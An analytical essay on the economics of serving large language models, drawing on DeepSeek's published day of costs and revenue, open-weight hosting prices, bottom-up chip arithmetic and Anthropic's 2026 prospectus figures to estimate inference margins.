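Prices that vary by time of day are more direct evidence of uneven demand. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, output from its V4 Pro model costs $3.96 per million tokens at peak times and $1.98 at other times, and input prices also halve off-peak. The peak runs from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 Universal Time, Monday to Friday, which is 35 of the week's 168 hours. In Beijing, those times are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., matching a Chinese office day with a two-hour lunch break.

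In early 2025, DeepSeek cut its prices every day between 16:30 and 00:30 Universal Time, by 50 percent for its V3 model and 75 percent for R1. The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* noted that this was the middle of the night in Beijing but included daytime in Europe and the United States. DeepSeek's quietest hours therefore fell when many foreign customers were at work, which suggests that most of its load came from China.

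DeepSeek's older discount for the eight quietest hours was a way to fill idle chips, while its newer, higher price for the seven busiest hours of a working day is a way to reduce a queue. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that the new peak rates were more than four times the previous ones, so even the off-peak rates more than doubled. DeepSeek (2026) presented the newer scheme as a way to let customers schedule their work more flexibly. A shortage of chips during office hours would explain both the peak pricing and the overall increase, and so would a decision to earn more from customers who can't shift their work. Neither the old nor the new prices show what a token cost DeepSeek at any hour.

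Other companies' prices are also hard to interpret. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the same open-weight model at $3.96 per million output tokens in real time, a quarter less for answers that can wait, and $1.98 for batch. The real-time and batch prices exactly match DeepSeek's own peak and off-peak rates. Two companies are unlikely to have costs that match to the cent, so Doubleword probably based its prices on DeepSeek's.

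### What premiums for speed reveal

A faster service needs smaller batches, and the provider must also keep chips free for requests that may arrive at any moment. If a provider runs its fast service at 50 percent utilisation and its ordinary one at 90, the fast tokens cost 1.8 times as much even at the same batch size. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises steadier speed than the standard service, even at peak demand, and 99.9 percent availability. OpenAI called this service priority processing until July 30, 2026.

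Anthropic's fast mode appears to run on separately managed capacity. It has its own usage limits, and customers of Anthropic's coding tool who exceed them drop back to standard speed and price. The two speeds also keep separate caches, so according to Anthropic, switching to fast mode mid-conversation means paying the full uncached input price for everything so far. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on fast mode, which would make sense if fast mode runs requests in small batches and keeps spare capacity, while discounted jobs fill whatever capacity is left.

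The premium for fast mode is weak evidence of what the extra speed costs to provide. In OpenAI's September list, fast mode cost 1.75 times the standard price for GPT-4.1, twice for GPT-5 and 2.5 times for GPT-5.5. OpenAI guaranteed more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-4.1, but only more than 50 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's premium may be higher because the model is harder to speed up or because its users are willing to pay more.

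Ultrafast mode also involves different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol running on systems from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 output tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. According to OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, capacity is limited and OpenAI decides which customers to admit, so the high price may help ration supply. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has announced months in advance that the price multiple will double from three to six on a fixed date. An introductory offer is a more likely reason than costs doubling on that date.

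## DeepSeek's published day of costs and revenue

AI companies rarely publish what their tokens cost to serve, so outsiders have to infer it from prices and benchmarks. On March 1, 2025, however, DeepSeek published token counts, server numbers and a cost estimate for 24 hours of its service on February 27 and 28. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the account appeared on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu under the title "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview". The service ran DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, which cost about the same per token to run because they have the same size and design.

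### The calculation

In those 24 hours the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Of the input tokens, 342 billion, or 56.3 percent, came from a cache on disk. The models ran on an average of 226.75 servers and 278 at peak, each with eight H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips.

DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Multiplying 226.75 servers by eight chips per server, 24 hours and $2 gives $87,072, exactly the daily cost DeepSeek stated. The figure therefore covers only server rent and excludes staff, training and any separate storage for the cached text.

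DeepSeek calculated its revenue as if customers had paid R1's prices for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists these as $0.14 per million tokens of cached input, $0.55 for uncached input and $2.19 for output. Cached input would have brought in $47,880, uncached input $146,300 and output $367,920, for a total of about $562,100. DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the difference comes from rounding in the token counts.

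Subtracting the rent leaves $474,955, which is 545 percent of the cost. The press repeated that percentage widely, and Pandaily called it a profit margin. Profit margins are usually measured against revenue, which gives 84.5 percent here. R1's prices were about six and a half times the serving cost.

### The cost of input and output

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate servers, so we can also use its figures to calculate the cost of each. Its *open infra index* gives average rates of 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached tokens, for a prefill server and 14,800 output tokens a second for a decode server.

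1. At its average rate, a prefill server handles 6.37 billion input tokens a day, so 608 billion tokens take 95.5 servers.
2. A decode server produces 1.28 billion output tokens a day, so 168 billion take 131.4 servers.
3. Together that makes 226.9 servers, almost exactly the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported.
4. Each server rents for $384 a day, so prefill costs about $36,700 and decode about $50,400.

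Dividing the costs by the token counts gives $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Assigning the whole cost of prefill to uncached input gives $0.14 per million uncached input tokens. The table compares these costs with the prices in the early-2025 edition of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The night prices were the same for both models.

| Per million tokens | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | R1 price | V3 price | Night price |
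|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $0.14 | $0.55 | $0.27 | $0.135 |
| All input, cached and uncached | $0.06 | $0.32 | $0.16 | $0.08 |
| Output | $0.30 | $2.19 | $1.10 | $0.55 |

Only uncached input at night sold for roughly what it cost to process. R1's output price was about seven times its cost and V3's was nearly four times, although the two models use the same chips for the same amount of time. DeepSeek evidently charged more for R1 because customers would pay more for it.

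The agreement in step 3 shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other, but it is only weak evidence that they are true, since DeepSeek may have calculated the average rates from the token and server counts. The SGLang team's near match on rented H100s is better evidence. Its cost of $0.20 per million output tokens is lower than DeepSeek's $0.30 because the team measured a steady full load, while DeepSeek's figure is an average over a real day and includes the cost of decode servers that were underused when traffic dipped.

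DeepSeek also kept the cost low by serving each user slowly, at 20 to 22 output tokens a second. At that speed, a decode server producing 14,800 tokens a second has about 700 responses in progress, or 88 per chip.

### How many tokens have to be paid for

The revenue is the weak part of the calculation, as DeepSeek acknowledged. V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek as saying its actual revenue was "substantially lower". DeepSeek didn't say how many of the tokens customers paid for.

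The published figures can be used to calculate how much of the day's usage would have to be paid for to cover its costs. The table assumes that paying customers send and receive the same mix of tokens as everyone else.

| Price charged for paid tokens | Daily revenue if all tokens are paid for | Inference margin if all are paid for | Paid share that covers the rent | Highest rent per chip-hour the full revenue would cover |
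|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, standard | $562,000 | 84.5% | 15% | $12.91 |
| V3, standard | $281,000 | 69% | 31% | $6.44 |
| Either model, at night | $140,000 | 38% | 62% | $3.22 |

Real sales were a mixture of the three rows. If half the tokens came from each model and a quarter of them fell in the discounted hours, customers would have to pay for about 25 percent of all tokens to cover the rent. API customers probably sent more input per output token than chat users, which would raise that percentage somewhat, because output brought in most of the revenue. If customers had paid for only 10 percent of tokens, the service would have lost money even at R1's prices, although each paid token sold for several times its serving cost.

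The assumed rent matters less. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for a one-year H100 contract, the daily cost would rise to about $102,000, and V3's standard prices would still leave a margin of 64 percent if every token were paid for. Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks would still leave a small margin, but at night prices any rent above $3.22 an hour would produce a loss.

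智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when demand was low, and that the published cost excludes those hours. A company with no other work for its chips would have to rent enough for peak demand all day. Renting 278 servers all day costs $106,752, which lowers the full-revenue margin to 81 percent at R1's prices and 62 percent at V3's. The outlet also reports that DeepSeek served the models at the numerical precision it had used in training, so it didn't save money by rounding the parameters more coarsely.

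Many readers in 2025 took the theoretical figure as a comment on other companies. 智东西 describes users who tagged OpenAI under the post, joked about having been robbed, and redid DeepSeek's sums with OpenAI's prices. Their result shows what DeepSeek would earn at those prices. OpenAI's own margin depends on the size of its models and batches, which DeepSeek's data don't show. Sacra's *DeepSeek's cache-driven API advantage*, a note from an investment research firm, takes the disclosure as a sign of an unusually high gross margin on API sales and says DeepSeek is more like a software business than a reseller of chips. The numbers support that for the API alone.

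### What DeepSeek earned

Later reports indicate that DeepSeek's actual revenue was far below the theoretical figure, which Capital Brief put at just over $200 million a year. In August 2026 the American news site The Information, citing people familiar with the company, reported DeepSeek's revenue for January to July. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) relays the figure as 475 million yuan, about ten times the revenue for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of roughly 48 million yuan, or $7 million.

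A year of server rent at the February 2025 level would be $32 million. DeepSeek's 2025 revenue would have covered a little over a fifth of that, so its service as a whole ran at a loss that year unless traffic fell substantially. Traffic may well have fallen, since DeepSeek disclosed its costs only weeks after releasing R1. The revenue figure is also a leak that DeepSeek did not comment on.

The same leak puts DeepSeek's gross margin for the first seven months of 2026 at 82.9 percent on API sales and 44.6 percent overall (张, 2026). The API margin is close to the theoretical 84.5 percent of the year before and implies that customers paid nearly six times the direct cost. That is hard to reconcile with the industry insider's claim to Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity.

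The gap between the two margins is a rough measure of what DeepSeek gives away. An overall margin of 44.6 percent on revenue of 475 million yuan leaves direct costs of about 263 million. Even if all the revenue had come from the API, API customers would account for only 81 million of those costs. At least 182 million yuan, or 69 percent of direct costs, therefore went to other uses, presumably in large part the free app and website.

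Gross margin leaves out most of DeepSeek's spending. 智东西 reports that DeepSeek made a net loss of 715 million yuan over the seven months and spent about 11 billion yuan, 23 times its revenue, on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. DeepSeek will use much of that equipment to serve customers or train models in later years.

### Prices since the disclosure

DeepSeek has since changed its prices several times, sometimes raising them. Apidog, a developer software company, records the launch prices of the V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) dates a permanent 75 percent price cut for V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, to May 22. The later rates come from DeepSeek's August price list and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026).

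| Date | Model | Output price per million tokens, quiet hours | Output price, other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | V3 | $0.55 | $1.10 |
| February 2025 | R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| April 2026 | V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro | $3.48 | $3.48 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | $0.87 | $0.87 |
| August 2026 | V4 Flash | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| August 2026 | V4 Pro | $1.98 | $3.96 |
| September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | $0.60 | $1.20 |

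*DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the May cut set off a price war in China. By the end of June, DeepSeek had announced that it would charge double in busy hours, which *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) compares to electricity pricing. The plan that took effect in August also raised the base price and, unlike the June version, exempted weekends.

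A steep rise after a steep cut could mean that the low price was a loss-making promotion. The leaked API margin is evidence against this, because it covers January to July, when V4 Flash cost $0.28 and V4 Pro spent more than two months at $0.87. But the margin is an average over all models, so V4 Pro could have sold at a loss while cheaper models made up for it. According to Fortune, DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably".

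DeepSeek's release notice, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, says the September price cut passes on savings from a new model that serves more users at a lower cost. The model uses 8 billion active parameters for an input token and 16 billion for an output token, compared with 37 billion for V3, and its KV cache takes up an eighth of the disk space of the previous generation's. Quiet-hour prices fell by 9 percent for output, 32 percent for uncached input and 57 percent for cached input, so the largest cut was on the tokens that rely most on the cache. DeepSeek published no new server counts or token totals, so outsiders cannot check how much of the saving it kept.

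The 2025 data allow a rough test of V4.1 Flash's prices. At its off-peak prices, the published day of traffic from February 2025 would have brought in about $142,000, well above the $87,072 it cost to serve with V3 and R1. V4.1 Flash should cost less to serve than those two because it has fewer than half the active parameters, although GPU rents have since risen and coding agents' conversations are much longer. The price of cached input, now $0.003 per million tokens, also looks less extreme given that V4.1 Flash's main cache is nearly 80 times smaller per token than V3's, while the price is only 23 times lower.

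DeepSeek first planned to move all V4 Pro requests to the new model on September 14, but Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, reports that DeepSeek reversed the decision before that date. Because the weights are public, other hosts can sell V4.1 Flash, and some prices have been far below DeepSeek's. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracks prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Until November 17 the October version of V4.1 Flash was available there at $0.108 per million output tokens, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's quiet-hour rate. The price then changed several times, and nine days later it was $0.60, the same as DeepSeek's. Costs don't change that fast, so at least some of those prices must have reflected promotions or changes in the choice of hosts.

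## Estimating what closed models cost to serve

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate what the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cost to serve. They can look at the prices of open-weight models, whose size anyone can check, or they can calculate a cost from assumptions about the model and its chips.

### Competing hosts of one model

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, any company can rent chips and sell access to it. These hosts sell nearly the same product and don't have to recover the cost of training. Competition should stop them from charging far more than their serving cost, and any host that charges less than that cost should eventually run out of money. If so, the price of a hosted model is an upper bound on what a model of that size costs an efficient operator to serve.

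The table gives prices per million tokens in late November 2026 for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, the second of which is from the Chinese company Moonshot. The prices come from the *DeepSeek* and *MoonshotAI* pages on the OpenRouter marketplace.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 104 billion |
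| Developer's own price, input and output | $1.32 and $3.96 (peak hours) | $3 and $15 |
| Range of output prices among listings | $0.75 to $5.94 | $9.50 to $22.50 |
| Busiest listing, average input price paid | $0.13 | $0.14 |
| Busiest listing, output price | $5.00 | $9.60 |

Average input prices are low because a cache supplied 83 percent of the input on the busiest V4 Pro listing and 91 percent on the busiest K3 listing.

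Output prices vary too widely for competition to have pushed every price down to cost. Like Doubleword, many hosts seem to start from the developer's price rather than their own costs. Ten of the 21 V4 Pro listings have an output price of exactly $3.96 before discounts, and ten of the 28 K3 listings are priced at exactly $3 and $15. DeepInfra, one of the hosts, once charged $3.48 for output, the same as DeepSeek's launch price in April, according to its guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026). It now charges $2.60.

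### Can a host sell below cost?

Investors could be subsidising some of these low prices. BTW Media's *Together AI and the margin test inside the GPU hour* reports that the host Together AI raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, and DeepInfra has raised $107 million. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private lenders fund the gap.

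At least one large host, Fireworks AI, does not appear to be losing money on its tokens. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts the company's gross margin at about 50 percent, on annualised revenue of $800 million in May 2026. Fireworks therefore charges about twice its direct costs on average, though it may sell some models at a loss.

Benchmarks allow a more direct test. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* measured an earlier trillion-parameter Moonshot design on the H200, with equal numbers of input and output tokens. A million tokens cost $0.97 at 46 tokens a second per user and $1.56 at 72. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 in June at $0.68 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens, which averages $2.05 for that mix. The price was about twice the measured cost at the lower speed and 1.3 times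 at the higher one. But the benchmark costs are based on fully used chips and the hourly cost of a large cloud company that owns them. A host whose H200s were idle half the time would spend $1.94 at the lower speed and barely break even, and would lose money at the higher speed.

A host can also save money by storing the parameters at lower precision, which can make the model slightly worse. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, checks for this by comparing each host's version of Kimi K3 with a reference version on three tests. Lower precision doesn't always reduce quality, though. Moonshot prepared K3 for 4-bit parameters during training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Higher precision doesn't always mean a higher price either, since DeepInfra moved V4 Pro from 4 bits to 8 and cut its output price by a quarter.

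Hosting prices overstate a large company's costs for two other reasons. The first is that some hosts have little traffic. Eleven of the 28 K3 listings each handled less than 1 percent of the model's tokens on OpenRouter, and unless those hosts have many customers elsewhere, their batches are small and their cost per token is high.

The other is that some hosts now pay the developer. *27th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes K3's licence, which requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT relays a Reuters report that Moonshot is seeking up to 30 percent of revenue in some of these agreements. At that rate, a host that charges $15 for a million output tokens keeps $10.50, and the rest helps pay for Moonshot's training. Alibaba is preparing similar terms for its next large model.

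### One price for a mix of tokens

Comparing a hosted model with a closed one requires a single price for each. A blended price is the average price per token for a given mix of cached input, new input and output. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates a blended price of $0.99 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's spring 2026 model, on long tasks such as coding. The list prices are $5 for input and $25 for output. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, sends about 300 input tokens for every output token when it uses Anthropic's coding agent, and more than 90 percent of its input comes from the cache.

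A cache rate of 91 percent reproduces their figure if we ignore the surcharge for storing new text. For every 301 tokens, the customer pays for 273 cached tokens at $0.50 per million, 27 new input tokens at $5 and one output token at $25. Cached and new input each make up about 46 percent of the bill, and output makes up 8 percent. The blended price depends heavily on the cache rate, and would be $1.48 per million tokens at 80 percent and $0.81 at 95 percent.

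With the same ratio of input to output, the busiest OpenRouter listings are priced at about $0.15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $0.17 for Kimi K3. If Opus 4.7 were the same size as K3, it should cost Anthropic no more than $0.17 to serve, an inference margin of at least 82 percent. But if it has five times as many active parameters and the cost rises in proportion, the upper limit on cost is $0.87 and the margin could be as low as 12 percent.

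The comparison therefore depends on the closed model's size. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI benchmarks and prices, treats Chinese developers' prices as a ceiling on the cost of serving any model of similar quality. But a developer may need a much larger model to reach slightly better quality.

### Calculating the cost from the chip up

The bottom-up method starts with the arithmetic that a token requires. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ideal cost of uncached input works out as follows:

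1. Each input token takes two operations per active parameter, or 100 billion operations. A million tokens take 100 quadrillion.
2. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the chip sustains 60 percent of that, the work takes 84 seconds.
3. At $2.50 an hour, 84 seconds cost about $0.06.
4. A GB200 chip working at 4 bits has a rated speed of 10,000 trillion operations a second. It needs 17 seconds, which cost $0.02 at $4.30 an hour.

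On these assumptions, a million input tokens cost between $0.02 and $0.06 to process, while DeepSeek charges $1.32 for uncached input at peak times. But the assumption that chips sustain 60 percent of their rated speed is generous. In February 2025, DeepSeek's prefill servers each processed about 32,200 uncached tokens a second, which for a model with 37 billion active parameters uses only 15 percent of the chips' rated 8-bit speed. Even in DeepSeek's profile of a busy system, the share was 29 percent. At 15 percent, the estimated H100 cost rises from $0.06 to $0.23.

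Outsiders have to guess nearly every input when estimating the cost of serving a closed flagship model. Suppose a hypothetical flagship uses 500 billion of its 4 trillion parameters for each token. Its operator stores the parameters at 8 bits each and serves the model on GB300 racks of 72 chips. Each chip is rated to perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes from memory per second, and rents for $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second.

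1. **Input:** a token needs a trillion operations. If the chips sustain 30 percent of their rated arithmetic, as in DeepSeek's profile, a million uncached tokens take 667 chip-seconds and cost $0.67.
2. **Output:** a batch of 1,000 conversations shares each reading of the parameters, so each output token requires reading 4 gigabytes of parameters. The conversations average 100,000 tokens, and the KV cache takes up 50 kilobytes per token, which adds 5 gigabytes. At 75 percent of the rated bandwidth, reading 9 gigabytes takes 1.5 milliseconds, so a million output tokens cost $1.50.
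3. **Utilisation:** if customers use half the capacity, the costs double to $1.33 for uncached input and $3.00 for output.
4. **Mix:** with the token mix behind the $0.99 price, and counting cached input as free, the blended cost is $0.13 per million tokens.

At Opus 4.7's prices, this flagship would have an inference margin of 87 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Uncached input, per million | Output, per million | Blended cost, per million | Margin at Opus 4.7's price |
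|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $3.00 | $0.13 | 87% |
| A trillion active parameters instead of 500 billion | $2.67 | $3.00 | $0.25 | 75% |
| Chips sustain 60% of rated arithmetic instead of 30% | $0.67 | $3.00 | $0.07 | 93% |
| 4-bit parameters, which double the arithmetic speed | $0.67 | $2.33 | $0.07 | 93% |
| Utilisation of 25% instead of 50%, or double the rent | $2.67 | $6.00 | $0.26 | 74% |
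| Batch of 250 instead of 1,000 | $1.33 | $7.00 | $0.14 | 85% |
| KV cache of 150 kilobytes per token instead of 50 | $1.33 | $6.33 | $0.14 | 86% |
| Cached input costs $0.10 per million instead of nothing | $1.33 | $3.00 | $0.22 | 78% |

The number of active parameters, the rent and utilisation matter most, because uncached input accounts for more than 90 percent of the baseline cost. Reducing the batch size more than doubles the cost of output but barely affects the total, because the customer receives only one output token for every 300 input tokens. But for a customer who sends and receives equal amounts of text with no caching, reducing the batch to 250 lowers the margin from 86 to 72 percent.

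Cached input provides nearly half the revenue in this mix, so a calculation that treats it as free to serve builds in a high margin. Storing and moving the caches costs money, but outsiders have little evidence of how much. A trillion active parameters, 25 percent utilisation and a cost of $0.10 for cached input would together cut the margin to 40 percent.

If conversations averaged 500,000 tokens instead of 100,000, a rack would have room for only about 670 of them, and output would cost about $10 per million tokens, still less than half of Opus 4.7's output price.

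### Scaling up DeepSeek's figures

Other estimates start from DeepSeek's published costs and scale them, which avoids having to guess how efficiently real chips run. In *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* (2025), Lee calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic had DeepSeek's cost per token, their gross margins would be about 97 percent on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At five times DeepSeek's cost, the margins would still be 84 and 87 percent. Lee called the exercise mostly a thought experiment, and the factor of five is an assumption.

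CodeSOTA replaced the single factor with four uncertain ones and drew 100,000 random combinations. Starting from DeepSeek's cost of $0.30 per million output tokens, it varied these quantities:

- active computing per token, from 1.5 to 10 times that of DeepSeek-V3, with 4 as the most likely value;
- the hourly cost of a chip, from 1 to 4.5 times DeepSeek's $2;
- the efficiency gain from better chips, from 1.5 to 4 times;
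- utilisation, from 35 to 80 percent.

The median cost was $2.41 per million output tokens, and 80 percent of the draws fell between $1.17 and $4.73. At a price of $25, that range gives margins of 81 to 95 percent on output. At $5, the price of Anthropic's small model Haiku, it gives margins of 5 to 77 percent, so small models could be priced close to cost even if flagship models are priced far above it.

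These ranges are CodeSOTA's judgments, so the 80 percent describes the spread of its assumptions, not the chance that the true cost lies in that range. The simulation may also count idle time twice, which would make its output cost too high. DeepSeek's $0.30 already includes underused servers, and dividing it by utilisation again gives roughly CodeSOTA's median.

CodeSOTA's estimate of input cost looks too low. Its median is $0.14 per million tokens, and it concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI earn margins of 95 percent or more on input. But DeepSeek's uncached input also cost $0.14, on a much smaller model. CodeSOTA's median output cost is eight times DeepSeek's, and applying the same factor to uncached input would give $1.12. At a price of $5, the margin on input would then be 78 percent. Coding agents use mostly input tokens, so for them the input estimate matters more than the output estimate.

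### SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's margin

Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in the first months of 2026, while its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. At the blended price of $0.99 per million tokens, a 70 percent margin would imply a cost of about $0.30, more than twice the invented flagship's $0.13. The two costs are compatible because the 70 percent margin seems to cover all of Anthropic's products, including subscriptions that sell tokens at a large discount.

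Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, so a rising margin needs an explanation. If Opus had earned a 38 percent margin before the cut and 70 percent after it, the cost per token would have had to fall by 84 percent. Nishball and colleagues consider a large fall plausible, because Anthropic moved to newer chips and improved its software. They report that software alone raised the throughput of a B300 serving DeepSeek R1 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second. The best GB300 rack configuration handled 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 configuration and cost about 70 percent more per chip-hour. Many customers also switched from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised the average price per token.

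Those gains come from open-weight models, and Anthropic's chips include Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which have less public data. SemiAnalysis estimates the companies' finances by product, price tier and type of customer, but it sells the full model to subscribers, so other people can't check most of the inputs. Sacra notes that the compute expense in Anthropic's accounts includes spending beyond serving customers, so the accounts don't show the margin directly either.

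### What a price change reveals

Flagship models became more expensive in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that GPT-5.4 launched in March at $2.50 for input and $15 for output. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI doubled those prices for GPT-5.5 in April. Anthropic announced Mythos, a more capable model than Opus, at $25 for input and $125 for output, five times the price of Opus.

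Higher costs may explain part of these increases, since the new models may be larger. Rising chip rents can't explain a doubling, because the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen only about 40 percent since October 2025. Nishball and colleagues think that AI companies can charge according to the value of the work because none of them has enough chips to serve the whole market. On that view, a price increase reflects a shortage and is weak evidence about cost.

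A company can also raise its prices without changing the price list. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says the model costs the same per token as Opus 4.6, but Finout's *Claude Opus 4.7 Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that the new model divides text into up to 35 percent more tokens, so the same work can cost up to 35 percent more. Processing more tokens also takes more computing, so the change may not have raised Anthropic's margin much.

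A change in the price of an existing model is more informative about serving costs than the price of a new one, because the model's size stays the same. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, and left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Rewritten kernels, the core programs that run on the chips, helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and other experiments produced over 15 percent more tokens from the same amount of computing.

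If both gains applied to Luna in full, its serving cost would have fallen by about 30 percent. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that spreading requests more evenly over the chips also "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no figure. Unless that saving was very large, either Luna's inference margin before the price cut was at least about 71 percent, or OpenAI now sells the model at a loss.

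Efficiency also can't easily explain why the three models' prices fell by such different amounts, since OpenAI describes most of the improvements as shared by the whole family. Competition is a likelier reason. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which compete more closely with Luna than with Sol. Tom's Hardware takes the cuts as a sign that margins will shrink or disappear, arguing that AI hasn't suddenly become cheaper to run. Measured throughput gains contradict that claim, although they don't show that costs fell as fast as prices.

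Luna's price before the cut may also have been unusually high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places the model roughly in the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families. GMI Cloud, a hosting company, lists GPT-5.4 nano at $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output, almost the same as Luna's current price. Luna launched at about five times the price of its predecessor in that tier, so the 80 percent cut largely reversed an earlier increase.

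## What Anthropic's accounts show

Estimates of what a closed model costs to serve depend on guesses about its size, chips and traffic. Anthropic's accounts don't include those details, but they do show the company's revenue and its spending on computing. Anthropic first published the accounts on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

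Anthropic has since amended the prospectus, which at first stopped at the end of June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November 2 amendment added the third quarter and left the earlier quarters' revenue unchanged. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated November 17, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold at $83 and began trading on November 19, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. No further quarter had ended by then, so the third quarter is the latest that any version could cover in full. Auditors have checked the annual accounts up to 2025 but not the 2026 quarters.

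### Revenue and compute in 2026

The table combines figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). First-quarter compute expense is the half-year total of $8.945 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), minus the second-quarter expense.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | All other operating expenses | Operating result |
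|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes training new models and other research, as well as running models for customers. In the second quarter, revenue exceeded this and all other expenses, including salaries and marketing, so Anthropic's prices were on average above full cost as the accounts measure it.

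The accounts also show a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this is almost no evidence about whether tokens are priced below cost. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it comes from convertible notes and similar contracts, which will turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable based on its cash flow in the first half. That test is easier to pass than one based on the operating result, because paying employees in shares lowers the operating result but uses no cash.

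### The lowest margin the accounts allow

The accounts can't show exactly what Anthropic spent on serving customers, but they limit how much it could have been. Serving cost is part of the compute expense, so it can't be larger than the whole:

inference margin ≥ 1 − (compute and infrastructure expense / revenue)

Counting all of Anthropic's chip costs as inference costs gives an inference margin of 28 percent in the first quarter, 52 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. The true margins must have been higher, because some of the chips were used for training and research.

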